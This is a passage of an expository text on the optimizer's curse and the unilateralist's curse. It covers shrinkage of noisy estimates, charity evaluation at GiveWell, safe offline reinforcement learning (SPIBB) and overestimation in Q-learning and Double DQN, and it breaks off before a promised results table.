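Sometimes several agents assess the same option and any one of them can go ahead without the others. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia, thinking they could do little harm. Many others could have done the same, but it took only one, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this example to illustrate what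 they call the unilateralist's curse. If everyone acts on their own judgment, whether the option is taken depends on the most optimistic person's estimate.

Their model has N agents who all want what is best for everyone. The initiative has a true value of μ, which doesn't depend on who carries it out, and each agent's estimate has an independent error. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, an agent wrongly judges a harmful initiative to be worthwhile with probability 1 − F(−μ). The probability that at least one of them does so is

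1 − F(−μ)ᴺ.

With μ = −1 and normal errors with σ = 1, a single agent goes ahead 16% of the time. The initiative goes ahead about 50% of the time with four agents, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth does it anyway.

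The curse can also lead to too little action when every member of a group has a veto, because the most pessimistic member then decides. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Some vetoes there, however, reflect national interests more than honest mistakes.

An agent that corrects only its own estimate is still subject to the curse. Suppose the prior has m = 0 and τ = 1, with σ = 1 and a threshold of 0. An agent on its own should act on any positive estimate, because the prior mean equals the threshold. But when others can also act, its decision matters only if none of them does. In that case their estimates were all low, which is evidence that the initiative is worth less. A rational agent should therefore estimate the initiative's value on the assumption that nobody else is willing to undertake it.

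Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, give a formula for how cautious the agents should be. If every agent acts only when its estimate exceeds T, the initiative goes ahead with probability 1 − F(T − μ)ᴺ. The best T maximizes the average of

μ × [1 − F(T − μ)ᴺ]

over the prior. With two agents it is 0.54, and with four it is 1. Here the threshold does rise with the number of estimates, unlike t', because each agent sees only its own, like a bidder in an auction.

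This approach requires each agent to know roughly how many others there are and how they will behave. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the calculation, so they also suggest simpler remedies, in which the agents could share their information, hold a vote, or let one person decide. To show how little the choice of person matters, they imagine a rule that lets the tallest agent decide for the group. The table applies their model to five agents with σ = 1.

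| How the five agents decide | Initiative worth −1 goes ahead | Initiative worth 1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts if its own estimate exceeds 0 | 58% | almost 100% |
| Each acts if its own estimate exceeds 1.13 (the best T) | 8% | 95% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They pool their estimates and use the average | 1% | 99% |

Sharing information works best in the model, but it isn't always possible. The agents may not know who the others are. If the question is whether to publish something dangerous, sharing the information may itself do the harm. People may also disagree after hearing all the evidence. In such cases, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an agent imagine how a majority would vote and act accordingly, or defer to laws and customs that already restrain unilateral action. They also cite American microbiologists who created a new procedure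 in 1974, pausing research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until a conference the following year could agree on safety guidelines.

All these remedies fall under what Bostrom and colleagues call the principle of conformity, which is that agents should act alone less often, by just enough to cancel the curse. They raise the objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their contemporaries. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones. People in the past may also have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse happened to push them closer to the right amount of unilateral action.

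*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the objection further. It argues that the pressures against acting alone are still strong, including loyalty, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. A general principle of conformity would add to these pressures, so the post argues that people who want to stop an action should explain what specific harm it would do. It lists people who did good by acting alone, such as Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman. The list can't show how often unilateral action works out, since it includes only admired people. But the point about existing pressures is a good one, because the model describes agents who act whenever their estimate is positive, and people who already hesitate may need no further correction.

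A commenter on the post adds that the model assumes everyone shares goals. Many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had been involved in what the papers revealed, so their silence was poor evidence that a leak would do harm. Another comment describes a population in which most people take their opinions from the same guru. Their agreement is then little better as evidence than the guru's opinion alone, and a majority vote could repeat the guru's mistake.

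In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later tests exist to catch the dangers. Most entrepreneurs overestimate their chances, yet society may benefit from their trying. The threshold for acting can be lower when someone else can stop the project later, because a mistaken first step then does little harm.

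Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, where those safeguards are weak. His examples include experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous, which scientists assessed with procedures designed for ordinary research. Rare disasters also leave little data, so estimates depend heavily on which model each person uses. The estimates therefore vary more, and the most optimistic one is likely to be further from the truth.

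## Choosing between a new option and a well-understood default

The proof that an inflated estimate leaves the choice unchanged assumes that all the estimates are equally reliable. They usually aren't when an agent compares a new option with one it knows well, and correcting the estimates can then change which option ranks higher.

### How unequal precision reverses a ranking

Suppose true values have mean m = 0 and standard deviation τ = 1. Option A is new, and a rough study puts its value at 3. Option B is more familiar, and a careful study puts its value at 1.5.

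| Option | Estimate | Error (σ) | Shrinkage factor (k) | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (new) | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B (familiar) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The naive agent takes A and the corrected agent takes B, which is worth twice as much on average. A's shrinkage factor is a quarter of B's, so A ranks first after the correction only if its estimate is more than four times B's, or above 6. Both agents would then take A.

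The highest estimates usually lie above the prior mean, so the naive agent usually errs in favour of the less reliable option. When every option looks worse than average, it errs in favour of the more reliable one. If it had to choose between A, with an estimate of −3, and B, with an estimate of −1.5, it would take B. The posterior means would be −0.6 for A and −1.2 for B, so A would be the better choice, because its bad estimate is more likely to be a mistake.

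The shrinkage factor k depends on how σ compares with τ, so a large σ doesn't always mean heavy shrinkage. New options may also vary more in true value. If A came from a group of options with τ = 4, its shrinkage factor would be 0.8, the same as B's. Its posterior mean would then be 2.4, and the naive agent would be right to choose A.

A simulation of an imaginary charity evaluator shows how much unequal precision can worsen a decision. The evaluator compares 30 charities by the number of lives they save per million dollars. Their true effects have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. Half of the charities have good evidence, with σ = 50, and the other half are speculative, with σ = 200. In 10,000 runs, a speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, even though the speculative charities were no better on average. The charity with the highest estimate among those with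 good evidence would usually have been the better choice. The table gives the averages for these settings.

| How the evaluator chooses | Lives it expects to save | Lives it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Highest raw estimate | 392 | 89 |
| Highest raw estimate among charities with good evidence | 194 | 155 |
| Highest posterior mean | 157 | 157 |

Ignoring the speculative charities works almost as well as the full correction. The corrected evaluator multiplies the speculative estimates by 0.2 and the others by 0.8, so a speculative charity seldom ranks first. But this assumes that both groups have the same spread of true effects. If the speculative charities' true effects had a standard deviation of 400, the one with the highest estimate would save about 620 lives on average, and an evaluator that ignored them would give up most of that benefit.

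Cruder remedies did less well in related simulations. With 30 speculative charities, the evaluator had to underestimate each by about 350 lives for its expectation for the top charity to be accurate. This doesn't improve the choice, because the ranking stays the same. Another remedy is to split the money among several of the highest-ranked charities. When σ varied between 1 and 200 across charities, splitting reduced the overestimate but saved fewer lives than giving everything to the top charity. Splitting did help when one charity's estimate was ten times as noisy as all the others, because that charity often ranked first and splitting moved money away from it.

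### Why an established default is hard to beat

An agent often knows the value of its current option almost exactly. Suppose this default is worth 1.0 and a new option is estimated at 1.5, with noise of standard deviation σ = 1. If the prior for the new option has mean m = 0 and standard deviation τ = 1, its posterior mean is 0.75. The naive agent switches and loses 0.25 on average. The corrected agent switches only if the estimate is above 2, because the correction raises the threshold from t = 1 to t' = 2.

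The new option needs an even higher estimate to justify a switch if the default has already beaten many rivals. Suppose a firm has tried ten suppliers thoroughly and kept the best. With the same prior, that supplier's true value averages 1.54. An eleventh supplier from the same market still has a prior mean of 0, so the firm should expect it to be 1.54 worse than the default, with only a one-in-eleven chance of being better. If σ = 1, the new supplier's estimate has to exceed about 3.1 to justify a switch. If the firm had kept the best of a hundred suppliers, the estimate would have to exceed about 5.

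The same reasoning applies to changes to something people have carefully tuned, such as a recipe or the settings of a machine. Near the best settings, most changes make things worse, so a sensible prior for a change's benefit has a negative mean. This isn't true of a default that someone adopted by accident and never tried to improve. A new technology may also come from a much better group of options than those the default has outperformed.

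The default's estimate was probably inflated when the agent first chose it, but long use has revealed its value. Suppose the firm originally picked its supplier from ten candidates using estimates with σ = 1. The supplier's estimate averaged 2.18 and its true value averaged 1.09, as in the earlier table. After years of using the supplier, the firm knows it is worth 1.09. The firm then assesses ten new candidates, and the highest estimate again averages 2.18. On average, the candidate with that estimate is worth no more than the current supplier, but it looks twice as good because experience has corrected only the current supplier's estimate.

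In this example, the naive firm switches 92% of the time and the corrected firm 47% of the time. The naive firm ends up with a supplier worth 1.15 on average, compared with 1.25 for the corrected firm and 1.09 for a firm that never switches. If each switch costs 0.1, the naive firm's average falls to 1.05, so it would do better never to switch. It will also find the new supplier disappointing, which will make the next set of candidates look attractive too.

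A long record removes the inflation in an option's estimated value only if the agent didn't choose the option because of that record. An investor who picks the fund with the best ten-year results out of hundreds still has an inflated estimate of that fund.

### Karnofsky's argument against taking estimates literally

Donors who compare charities often have to weigh rough estimates against well-supported ones. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, criticizes people who calculate each programme's expected value from a series of guesses and then choose the programme with the highest result. Even if each result is as likely to be too low as too high, this method ignores the quality of the evidence. Someone who followed it might let a child drown rather than ruin a $1,000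 suit, and give the $1,000 to medical research on a wild guess that it would save two lives.

Karnofsky's simplest example compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant's rating more. The website BeerAdvocate handled the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average score of 3.66. Under that rule, three five-star reviews give a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70.

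BeerAdvocate's rule is the shrinkage formula with k = v/(v + 10), where v is the number of reviews. Ten is the right number if the variance among reviews of the same beer is ten times the variance in true quality among beers. Karnofsky points out that the site gave no reason for choosing ten, and he recalls that its rankings changed dramatically when it lowered the number. A site with millions of reviews could measure both variances, but a charity evaluator usually can't, and may not know whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, health charities or charities in general.

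He also applies the formula to extravagant claims. Suppose m = 0 and τ = 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X, on evidence so poor that σ is also X. The posterior mean is then

X/(X² + 1).

The posterior mean is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10, and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. A donor who instead multiplied every claim by the same small number, such as 1%, would still favour the largest one. Karnofsky therefore opposes such arbitrary discounts, even when they seem cautious.

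In the comments on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord of Giving What We Can agreed that estimates need this kind of correction, but he thought Karnofsky had confused the aim of maximizing expected value with the method of calculating it. In Ord's view, the argument counts only against using raw estimates as expected values. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post, defended a broader reading. He argued that maximizing expected value may be the right goal, but that explicit calculations are so hard to do well that intuition and rules of thumb often come closer to achieving it.

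Ord also disagreed with using a normal prior for extravagant claims, where the shape of the prior matters a great deal. A Cauchy prior is also bell-shaped but makes extreme values far more likely. If it is centred on zero with a scale of 1, the posterior mean for a claim of 1,000 would be about 0.95, which is still a small fraction of the claim but almost a thousand times the figure from the normal prior. So Karnofsky's conclusion that larger claims deserve less weight depends on the normal prior, unlike the case for favouring the restaurant with 200 reviews.

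### Whether anyone has the prior

Christian Smith, a former research analyst at GiveWell, argues that the Bayesian remedy requires information that donors rarely have. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he accepts that it may work well for an organisation that has made many estimates and precisely measured what the same activities achieved. But few people have rigorously measured the effects of charitable programmes, and some causes are too new to have a record. He borrows David Chapman's term "wrong-way reduction" for a simple solution that depends on something people don't usually have.

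One way to get a prior without data is to treat all possibilities as equally likely. This works if a friend is waiting one block away and you don't know in which direction, since you will soon find her whichever way you go first. But if you know that a vitamin supplement is beneficial at one dose and have to guess what happens at three times that dose, asking an expert would be better than assigning equal probabilities to a stronger and a weaker effect.

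Karnofsky's solution is to use an intuitive prior, because he thinks writing it down would leave out much of what he knows. Christian Smith replies that someone who really had a prior could describe it and put it into the formula. Smith thinks Karnofsky's method is sensible but closer to ordinary critical thinking than to Bayesian statistics.

David Barry, a commenter on the GiveWell post, showed how much the prior can matter. He supposed that a type of charity was estimated to save a life for about $100, and that this figure was among the best 5%. A typical charity would then need about $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but only about $260 if they differ by a factor of 10. Barry thought this kind of disagreement explained why GiveWell and Giving What We Can made different recommendations.

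One reply to Christian Smith is that ranking options by raw estimates also relies on a prior. It gives the same ranking as correcting the estimates with an infinitely wide prior, and hardly anyone believes that the true values of charities vary without limit.

A second reply is that a rough idea of the prior may be enough to make the choice. In the example, if m = 0, option B has a higher posterior mean than option A whenever τ is below about 1.87, so an agent unsure whether τ is 0.5 or 1.5 should still take B. The agent doesn't need to know m exactly either, since with τ = 1, B has the higher posterior mean for any m below 1. It does need a more precise prior to estimate how much B is worth.

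An agent that has assessed many similar options can also learn the prior from its estimates. The variance of the estimates is τ² + σ², so subtracting σ² leaves τ². This method is least reliable for very noisy estimates, which need the most correction. Suppose the estimates for a group of charities have a variance of 50,000. If σ is 200, then τ is 100 and k is 0.2. But if σ is 180, k is 0.35, and if σ is 215, k is only 0.08. A donor who misjudges σ by about a tenth could expect roughly twice or half as much as they should from a speculative charity.

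Christian Smith recommends learning more about a subject, funding programmes whose results people can observe quickly, and favouring options that look good under several models, instead of relying on raw estimates. Insecticide-treated bednets are his example of a well-supported option. Randomized trials have found that they reduce deaths, national data are consistent with this, and separate evidence supports the steps by which they prevent malaria. Karnofsky gives similar advice. This advice also fits the Bayesian approach, because independent evidence makes σ smaller. But an agent that picks the option supported by the most models is still selecting a maximum, so it will tend to overestimate how widely the evidence supports its choice.

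GiveWell has relied on judgment about particular programmes. Its case for deworming depends heavily on follow-ups to a single study that suggested large income gains, and it has multiplied the estimated benefit by 0.13 because the result might not hold up. By 2019 it had looked for a general adjustment for the optimizer's curse and found none that seemed promising, which supports Christian Smith's doubts about a universal formula. His objection is weaker against the more modest practice of ranking a poorly supported option below a well-supported one when a wide range of plausible priors would give the same ranking.

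### Learning from a fixed batch of data

Computer programs that learn from past records face the same choice between unfamiliar actions and a known default. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, from the rewards its actions bring. In offline, or batch, reinforcement learning, the program can't try actions itself and has to learn from a fixed set of records that an existing policy, called the baseline, produced. Offline learning is useful in areas such as crop management and clinical tests, where a bad policy could do harm for years before anyone noticed.

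The records usually contain many examples of the actions the baseline takes most often and few examples of the rest. Suppose the baseline's usual action succeeds 50% of the time and appears a thousand times in the records. Three other actions succeed 30% of the time and appear twice each. In about 25% of such situations, at least one of the three will have succeeded both times. Its estimated success rate will then be 100%, and a program that picks the action with the highest estimate will replace the usual action with a worse one.

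*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposes a simple method, SPIBB, to keep an agent from abandoning a well-understood default because it overestimates a new option. SPIBB counts how often each action appears in the records for each situation. If the count is below a chosen minimum, the new policy takes that action in that situation exactly as often as the baseline does. The policy gives all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.

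Suppose the baseline goes left 50% of the time, right 30%, up 10% and down 10%, and the records contain too few examples of up and down. The new policy still goes up 10% of the time and down 10%, no matter how good either looks in the records. If right has a higher estimate than left, it goes right the other 80% of the time. Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that may take poorly recorded actions less often than the baseline does, but never more often.

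The researchers tested both versions on a grid of 25 squares, where a program had to travel from one corner to the opposite one. It moved in the direction it chose only 75% of the time. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They repeated the experiment 100,000 times, each time generating new records and training one policy with each of several methods. They then compared the methods' average scores across all runs and across the worst 1%.

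Ordinary batch learning, which uses the raw estimates directly, improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies. Adding more records didn't reliably help, because even large batches contained some actions only once or twice. The SPIBB variant had one of the two best average scores, and even its worst 1% of runs stayed above the baseline. When the records came from randomly chosen actions, ordinary batch learning did improve steadily with more data, which fits the explanation that uneven coverage had caused the earlier failures.

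A method that subtracted a penalty for rarely recorded actions did as well as the SPIBB variant on average, but it did extremely badly in some runs with small batches and needed careful tuning. The method behaved like ordinary batch learning if the penalty was slightly too small, and if it was slightly too large, the program stayed in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, instead of going to the goal.

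Falling back on the baseline helps more when the baseline is good. Laroche and colleagues also generated random environments with 50 situations and four actions. When the baseline was close to the best possible policy, only the SPIBB methods remained safe in their worst runs. When it was poor, ordinary batch learning did better with small batches, because almost any change was an improvement and SPIBB was too cautious. This fits the view that an agent should start with lower expectations for the alternatives when the default is well optimized.

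In another test, a neural network combined with SPIBB steered a simulated helicopter. The same network without SPIBB did worse than the baseline on average and got the worst possible score in its worst 10% of runs. With a high enough minimum count, SPIBB improved on the baseline by both measures.

The method guarantees that the new policy will probably not be much worse than the baseline, but only with a very large amount of data. To limit the risk of losing more than 0.1 on the grid to 5%, the formula that Laroche and colleagues start from requires about 8 million records of each action in each square. Their experiments used minimum counts of roughly 5 to 20, so the main evidence for the method is its performance in those experiments.

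Later work has relaxed some of its requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaced the sharp cutoff with a limit on change that tightens as uncertainty grows. This is closer to shrinkage, and it improved results on both small and large tasks. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) dealt with records of human decisions, where nobody has written down the baseline. Estimating the baseline from those records reduced performance only slightly.

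Researchers still treat poorly covered actions as a central problem. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes two common remedies, keeping the new policy close to actions the data support or making the value estimates of other actions more pessimistic. In *Deep SPI* (2025), Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke extended safe policy improvement to programs that keep collecting data as they learn. They proved that, under certain conditions, keeping each new policy close to the current one leads to steady improvement. On a standard set of 57 Atari games, their algorithm matched or beat strong existing methods.

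In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) point out that falling back on a baseline is still dangerous if the baseline itself is dangerous. They add a "shield" that forbids some actions. For each possible result of an action, they calculate a range of probabilities that fits the records. For one probability at 95% confidence, the range extends 0.96 either side of the estimate after two records, which makes it almost useless, but only 0.10 either side after 200. The shield assumes the worst probabilities within these ranges and forbids actions that leave too low a chance of reaching a target safely. In most of their tests on four tasks, it prevented unsafe policies and improved both average and worst-case results, especially when data were scarce. But the user has to know in advance which situations are unsafe and which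 results each action can have.

### When the unfamiliar option is worth trying

Correcting an estimate is different from being averse to risk. Suppose the default is worth 1.0 and a new option has an estimate of 2.4, with m = 0 and τ = σ = 1. The new option's posterior mean is 1.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and the corrected agent takes it because 1.2 exceeds 1.0. An agent that subtracted another 0.7 for safety would keep the default and lose 0.2 on average. This caution may be justified for other reasons, for instance if a bad result would bankrupt the agent, but the optimizer's curse doesn't justify it, because the posterior mean already corrects for the unreliable estimate. Requiring near-certainty that a challenger is better can cause the same loss, as in the champion-challenger example.

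An unfamiliar option can be worth trying even when its posterior mean is below the default's value. Take the earlier choice between a default worth 1.0 and a new option with a posterior mean of 0.75. Suppose one trial would reveal the new option's true value and the agent could then go back to the default. Trying the new option gives up 0.25 on average. But the chance to keep the new option if it turns out to be better is worth about 0.17 each time the agent faces the choice again, so the trial is worthwhile if the agent will face the choice at least twice more.

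The naive agent's mistake is harmless here because the corrected agent would also try the new option. But the naive agent can also try new options too rarely. If the new option's estimate were 0.9, the naive agent would never try it, because it always takes the option with the highest estimate. The new option's posterior mean would be only 0.45, but trying it would still be worthwhile for an agent that expected to face the choice at least seven more times.

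This explains why methods for different kinds of learning treat uncertainty in opposite ways. Programs that can keep experimenting often favor uncertain actions, a principle called "optimism in the face of uncertainty". Laroche and colleagues describe their method as its pessimistic counterpart. A program that learns from a fixed batch of data can't test an action before someone uses its policy, so it gains nothing from the action's uncertainty. Laroche and colleagues add that more exploration may be better if the program will receive new batches later.

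An agent can also learn about an option by studying it more closely. In the charity simulations, the top-ranked of 30 speculative charities typically saved 85 lives per million dollars. When better research reduced σ from 200 to 50 for every charity, the top-ranked one typically saved 181. A donor with $100 million could therefore spend up to $53 million on that research and still save at least as many lives with the rest. Real research might reduce the errors much less, and a charity might use so much money less effectively. But a corrected agent that only moved its money to familiar charities would miss the gain from finding out which speculative ones are good.

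## Early choices that rest on the estimated value of later ones

Many choices lead to further choices. A company that buys a laboratory will later have to decide which of its drugs to develop. To judge whether the laboratory is worth buying, the company has to estimate the value of that later choice, and the obvious figure to use is the estimated value of the most promising drug. That figure is probably too high. The error may not affect which drug the company develops, but the company also uses the figure to decide whether to buy the laboratory. The proof that an inflated estimate leaves the choice unchanged relies on the assumption that nobody uses the estimates again after the ranking.

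### A branch with ten worthless options

Suppose branch A of a plan pays 1.0 for certain. Branch B leads to ten options, of which the agent can take one. All ten are truly worth 0, and the agent estimates each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages 1.54, so that is how much the naive agent thinks B is worth on average. It enters B whenever at least one estimate is above 1, which has a probability of

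1 − Φ(1)¹⁰ = 82%.

The agent loses 1.0 each time it enters B. The whole loss comes from the earlier choice, because the ten options at the later choice are equally bad.

If the agent's prior for such options has m = 0 and τ = 1, the corrected agent halves every estimate. It enters B only if the highest estimate is above 2, which happens in 21% of cases. Both agents wrongly enter B in those cases, so that mistake isn't a distortion. In roughly 60% of cases, only the naive agent makes the mistake.

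The table shows how B's appeal changes with the number of options and the size of the errors. B's true value is 0 in every row.

| Options in B | Error (σ) | Average naive value of B | How often the naive agent enters B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.56 | 29% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.54 | 82% |
| 30 | 1 | 2.04 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 21% |
| 10 | 2 | 3.08 | 98% |

A branch therefore looks better than it is if it leads to many options or if the agent's estimates of them are noisy. Longer plans make this worse because there are more of them to compare. With ten options at each step, an agent compares a hundred two-step plans or a thousand three-step plans. If all the plans are equally good and the agent's estimates of them have independent errors with σ = 1, it overestimates the best-looking plan by an average of 2.51 with two steps and 3.24 with three.

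This inflation doesn't always lead to a wrong first choice. If every route through the plan ends in one option, and all those options share a prior and the same σ, correcting the estimates changes the value of every branch from V to m + k(V − m), however many choices and chance events lie along it. The correction therefore can't change which branch ranks first. For example, if m = 0 and τ = σ = 1, a branch with ten options has an average naive value of 2.18 and an average corrected value of 1.09, while a branch with two options averages 0.80 and 0.40. Having more options is a real advantage when their true values vary, and the naive agent's only error is to overestimate that advantage.

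The size of the advantage matters when the agent compares it with an exactly known amount. If the larger branch costs 1.0 to enter, the naive agent expects on average to gain 1.38 in return but actually gains 0.69. The sure payment in branch A has the same effect.

The ranking can also go wrong when all the options within a branch have the same value. Suppose one branch has two options worth 0.5 each, another has ten options worth 0 each, and σ = 1. The naive agent values the first branch at 1.06 on average and the second at 1.54. An agent that knew the options within each branch were equally valuable would average their estimates instead of taking the highest, which would give the correct values, 0.5 and 0, on average.

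### Decision trees

A decision tree diagrams a plan whose branching points are either choices or chance events. To find the plan's value, an analyst works backwards from the end, averaging at each chance event and taking the highest value at each choice. Rogard, Gelman and Lu (2005), in *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, studied what happens when the analyst has only estimates to work with.

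Their example has two methods of teaching mathematics, each of which works better in some school districts than in others. Researchers measure test scores under both methods in every district to learn which method each district should use. They also want to know the value of the tree, which is the national average score if every district used its better method.

The natural approach is to take the higher measured score in each district and average those scores over the country. Suppose the two methods are equally good everywhere and each measured score has an error of 1 point. The higher score in a district is then 0.56 points too high on average, and so is the national figure. Studying more districts doesn't help, because every district's figure tends to be too high, so the errors don't cancel.

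In his blog post *The optimizer's curse*, Andrew Gelman points out that each local choice in a decision tree can be the best one available given the data, even though the estimated value of the whole tree is systematically too high. In his view, the curse affects that estimate and not the choices.

But the second figure can affect a choice made earlier. Suppose a ministry with 20 districts is deciding whether to let each one use its better method or to impose one method on the whole country. If the methods are equally good everywhere, local choice gains nothing, but it appears to gain about 0.56 points. The better-looking national method appears to gain only about 0.13, because averaging over 20 districts removes most of the error before the ministry picks the higher score. If supporting two methods costs the equivalent of 0.2 points, a naive ministry will usually still allow local choice,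 because its apparent advantage is about 0.43 points.

Rogard and colleagues measure the overestimate against the method that is actually better in each district, so it is what Berman and colleagues call a global winner's curse. A ministry that sometimes picked the worse method would be more disappointed than their figures suggest.

Two corrections reduced the bias in simulations with 20 districts and only three observations of each method per district. One was a bootstrap, and the other was a Bayesian correction that learned from all the districts how much true scores vary. Shrinkage usually reduces variance but adds some bias, but here it reduced both.

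The Bayesian estimates were less consistently helpful for picking the better method in each district. When the two methods had almost the same national average, using these estimates didn't always lead to better choices than using the raw scores. When one method was clearly better nationally, the estimates led to much better choices in some settings and about equally good ones in others. It makes sense that they would help more in this case, because the two methods have different prior means, and the choice for a district with little data should favor the method that does better elsewhere.

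### How Q-learning passes inflation backwards

Some computer programs learn plans by repeatedly using estimates of later choices to value earlier ones. The best-known method is Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Suppose it takes the action, receives a reward r and arrives in a new situation s'. It then moves its estimate towards

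r + γ × max Q(s', a'),

where the maximum is over all the actions a' available in the new situation. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A program learning to cross a maze might get a reward only at the exit. It first learns that the last step is valuable, then that the step before is valuable because it leads there, and so on back to the entrance. Errors spread backward in the same way, so if the program overestimates the best action in one situation, it will also overestimate every action that leads to that situation, and then the actions that lead to those.

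Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large this effect could be. They considered programs that face too many situations to store a separate estimate for each, and so use something like a neural network to generalize from similar situations. This leaves some error in the estimates. If n actions are equally good and their errors are independent and evenly spread between −ε and ε, each update is too high by γc on average, where

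c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

This is the largest average overestimate such errors can cause in one update. If the best action's range of error doesn't overlap with any other action's, the overestimate is zero. Thrun and Schwartz expected the problem to be worse in navigation, where many movements are about equally good, than in games with few good moves.

Suppose a program has five actions in each situation, with ε = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, so that c = 0.2. The final step to the goal is worth 1. The true values of the three steps before it, going backwards, are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. But if the program overestimates by the full amount at every update, it values them at 1.08, 1.15 and 1.22. These values rise with distance from the goal, so moving away from it looks better than moving toward it. Thrun and Schwartz prove that under such constant overestimation Q-learning should fail whenever γ is above 1/(1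 + c), which is 0.83 here.

A smaller γ avoids this, but it also brings the values of all situations far from the goal close to zero, so even a small overestimate can reverse their order. Thrun and Schwartz calculated how accurate the estimates must be if the program has learned every value on a path correctly except the first. With five actions and the best possible γ, the errors must stay below 6.5% of the final reward for a path of 10 steps and below 0.94% for a path of 60.

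They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. With their most successful method of generalizing, learning failed completely when γ was 0.98. With one of the less successful methods, the program often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no plan could earn more than 1. The failure at 0.98 fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since a γ close to 1 can make learning harder for other reasons. The overestimates are more direct evidence of inflation.

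More data reduces the inflation, but slowly. *ADDQ* (2025) analyses a problem much like the worked example, in which one action leads to k options with noisy rewards. After n attempts, the overestimate is at least of the order of σ√(k log k)/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single reward. Extra options increase the overestimate more here than in the earlier table because they share the attempts. With 1,000 attempts divided equally among ten equally good options, the highest average reward is too high by about 0.15σ, compared with about 0.43σ for forty options.

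Overestimates may also take longer to disappear than underestimates. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derived separate limits on how long each kind of error can last, and the limit for overestimates was looser. Taking the maximum can select a positive error and pass it on, but tends to leave out negative ones. Lee calls the looser limit indirect evidence, because it doesn't mean that overestimates last longer in every case.

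### Uneven overestimation in Atari games

In the analysis by Thrun and Schwartz, the errors were random and independent. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed that overestimation needs neither assumption. Suppose m actions all have the same true value, and the program's errors add up to zero across them but have an average square of C. The highest estimate must then be too high by at least

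√(C/(m − 1)).

With five actions and C = 1, the overestimate is at least 0.5, a value it reaches when four of the errors are 0.5 and the fifth is −2. The bound gets smaller as the number of actions grows only because it describes this unusual pattern of errors. With independent normal errors of the same size, the average overestimate is 1.16 for five actions and grows as actions are added.

Van Hasselt and his co-authors note that overestimating every value by the same amount wouldn't make a policy worse, because the program would still prefer the same actions. In practice, the errors differ between situations and actions, so when the program uses these values to update earlier ones, it passes back wrong information about which situations are better than others.

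The researchers tested whether this happens in practice by studying DQN, a program that combines Q-learning with a neural network to learn Atari video games from screen pixels. DQN uses two copies of its network, one that learns continuously and an older one that the program refreshes every 10,000 steps. In ordinary DQN, the older copy both picks the best next action and estimates its value. The researchers' version, Double DQN, uses the current network to pick the action and the older copy to estimate its value.

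This resembles sample splitting, which made choices worse in the experiments of Berman and colleagues. Those experiments involved no further choices once the winner was known, but in Q-learning a more accurate estimate of the winner's value can improve all the choices that lead up to it.

The researchers trained DQN and Double DQN on 49 games, with 200 million frames per game, and kept all other settings the same. They compared each program's value estimates with the rewards its finished policies earned. DQN overestimated in all 49 games, though by very different amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its estimates grew enormously. Double DQN's estimates were much more accurate, and its learning was more stable.

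The table gives the scores across all 49 games, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. The second test started from positions in a human expert's games, so a program couldn't succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves.

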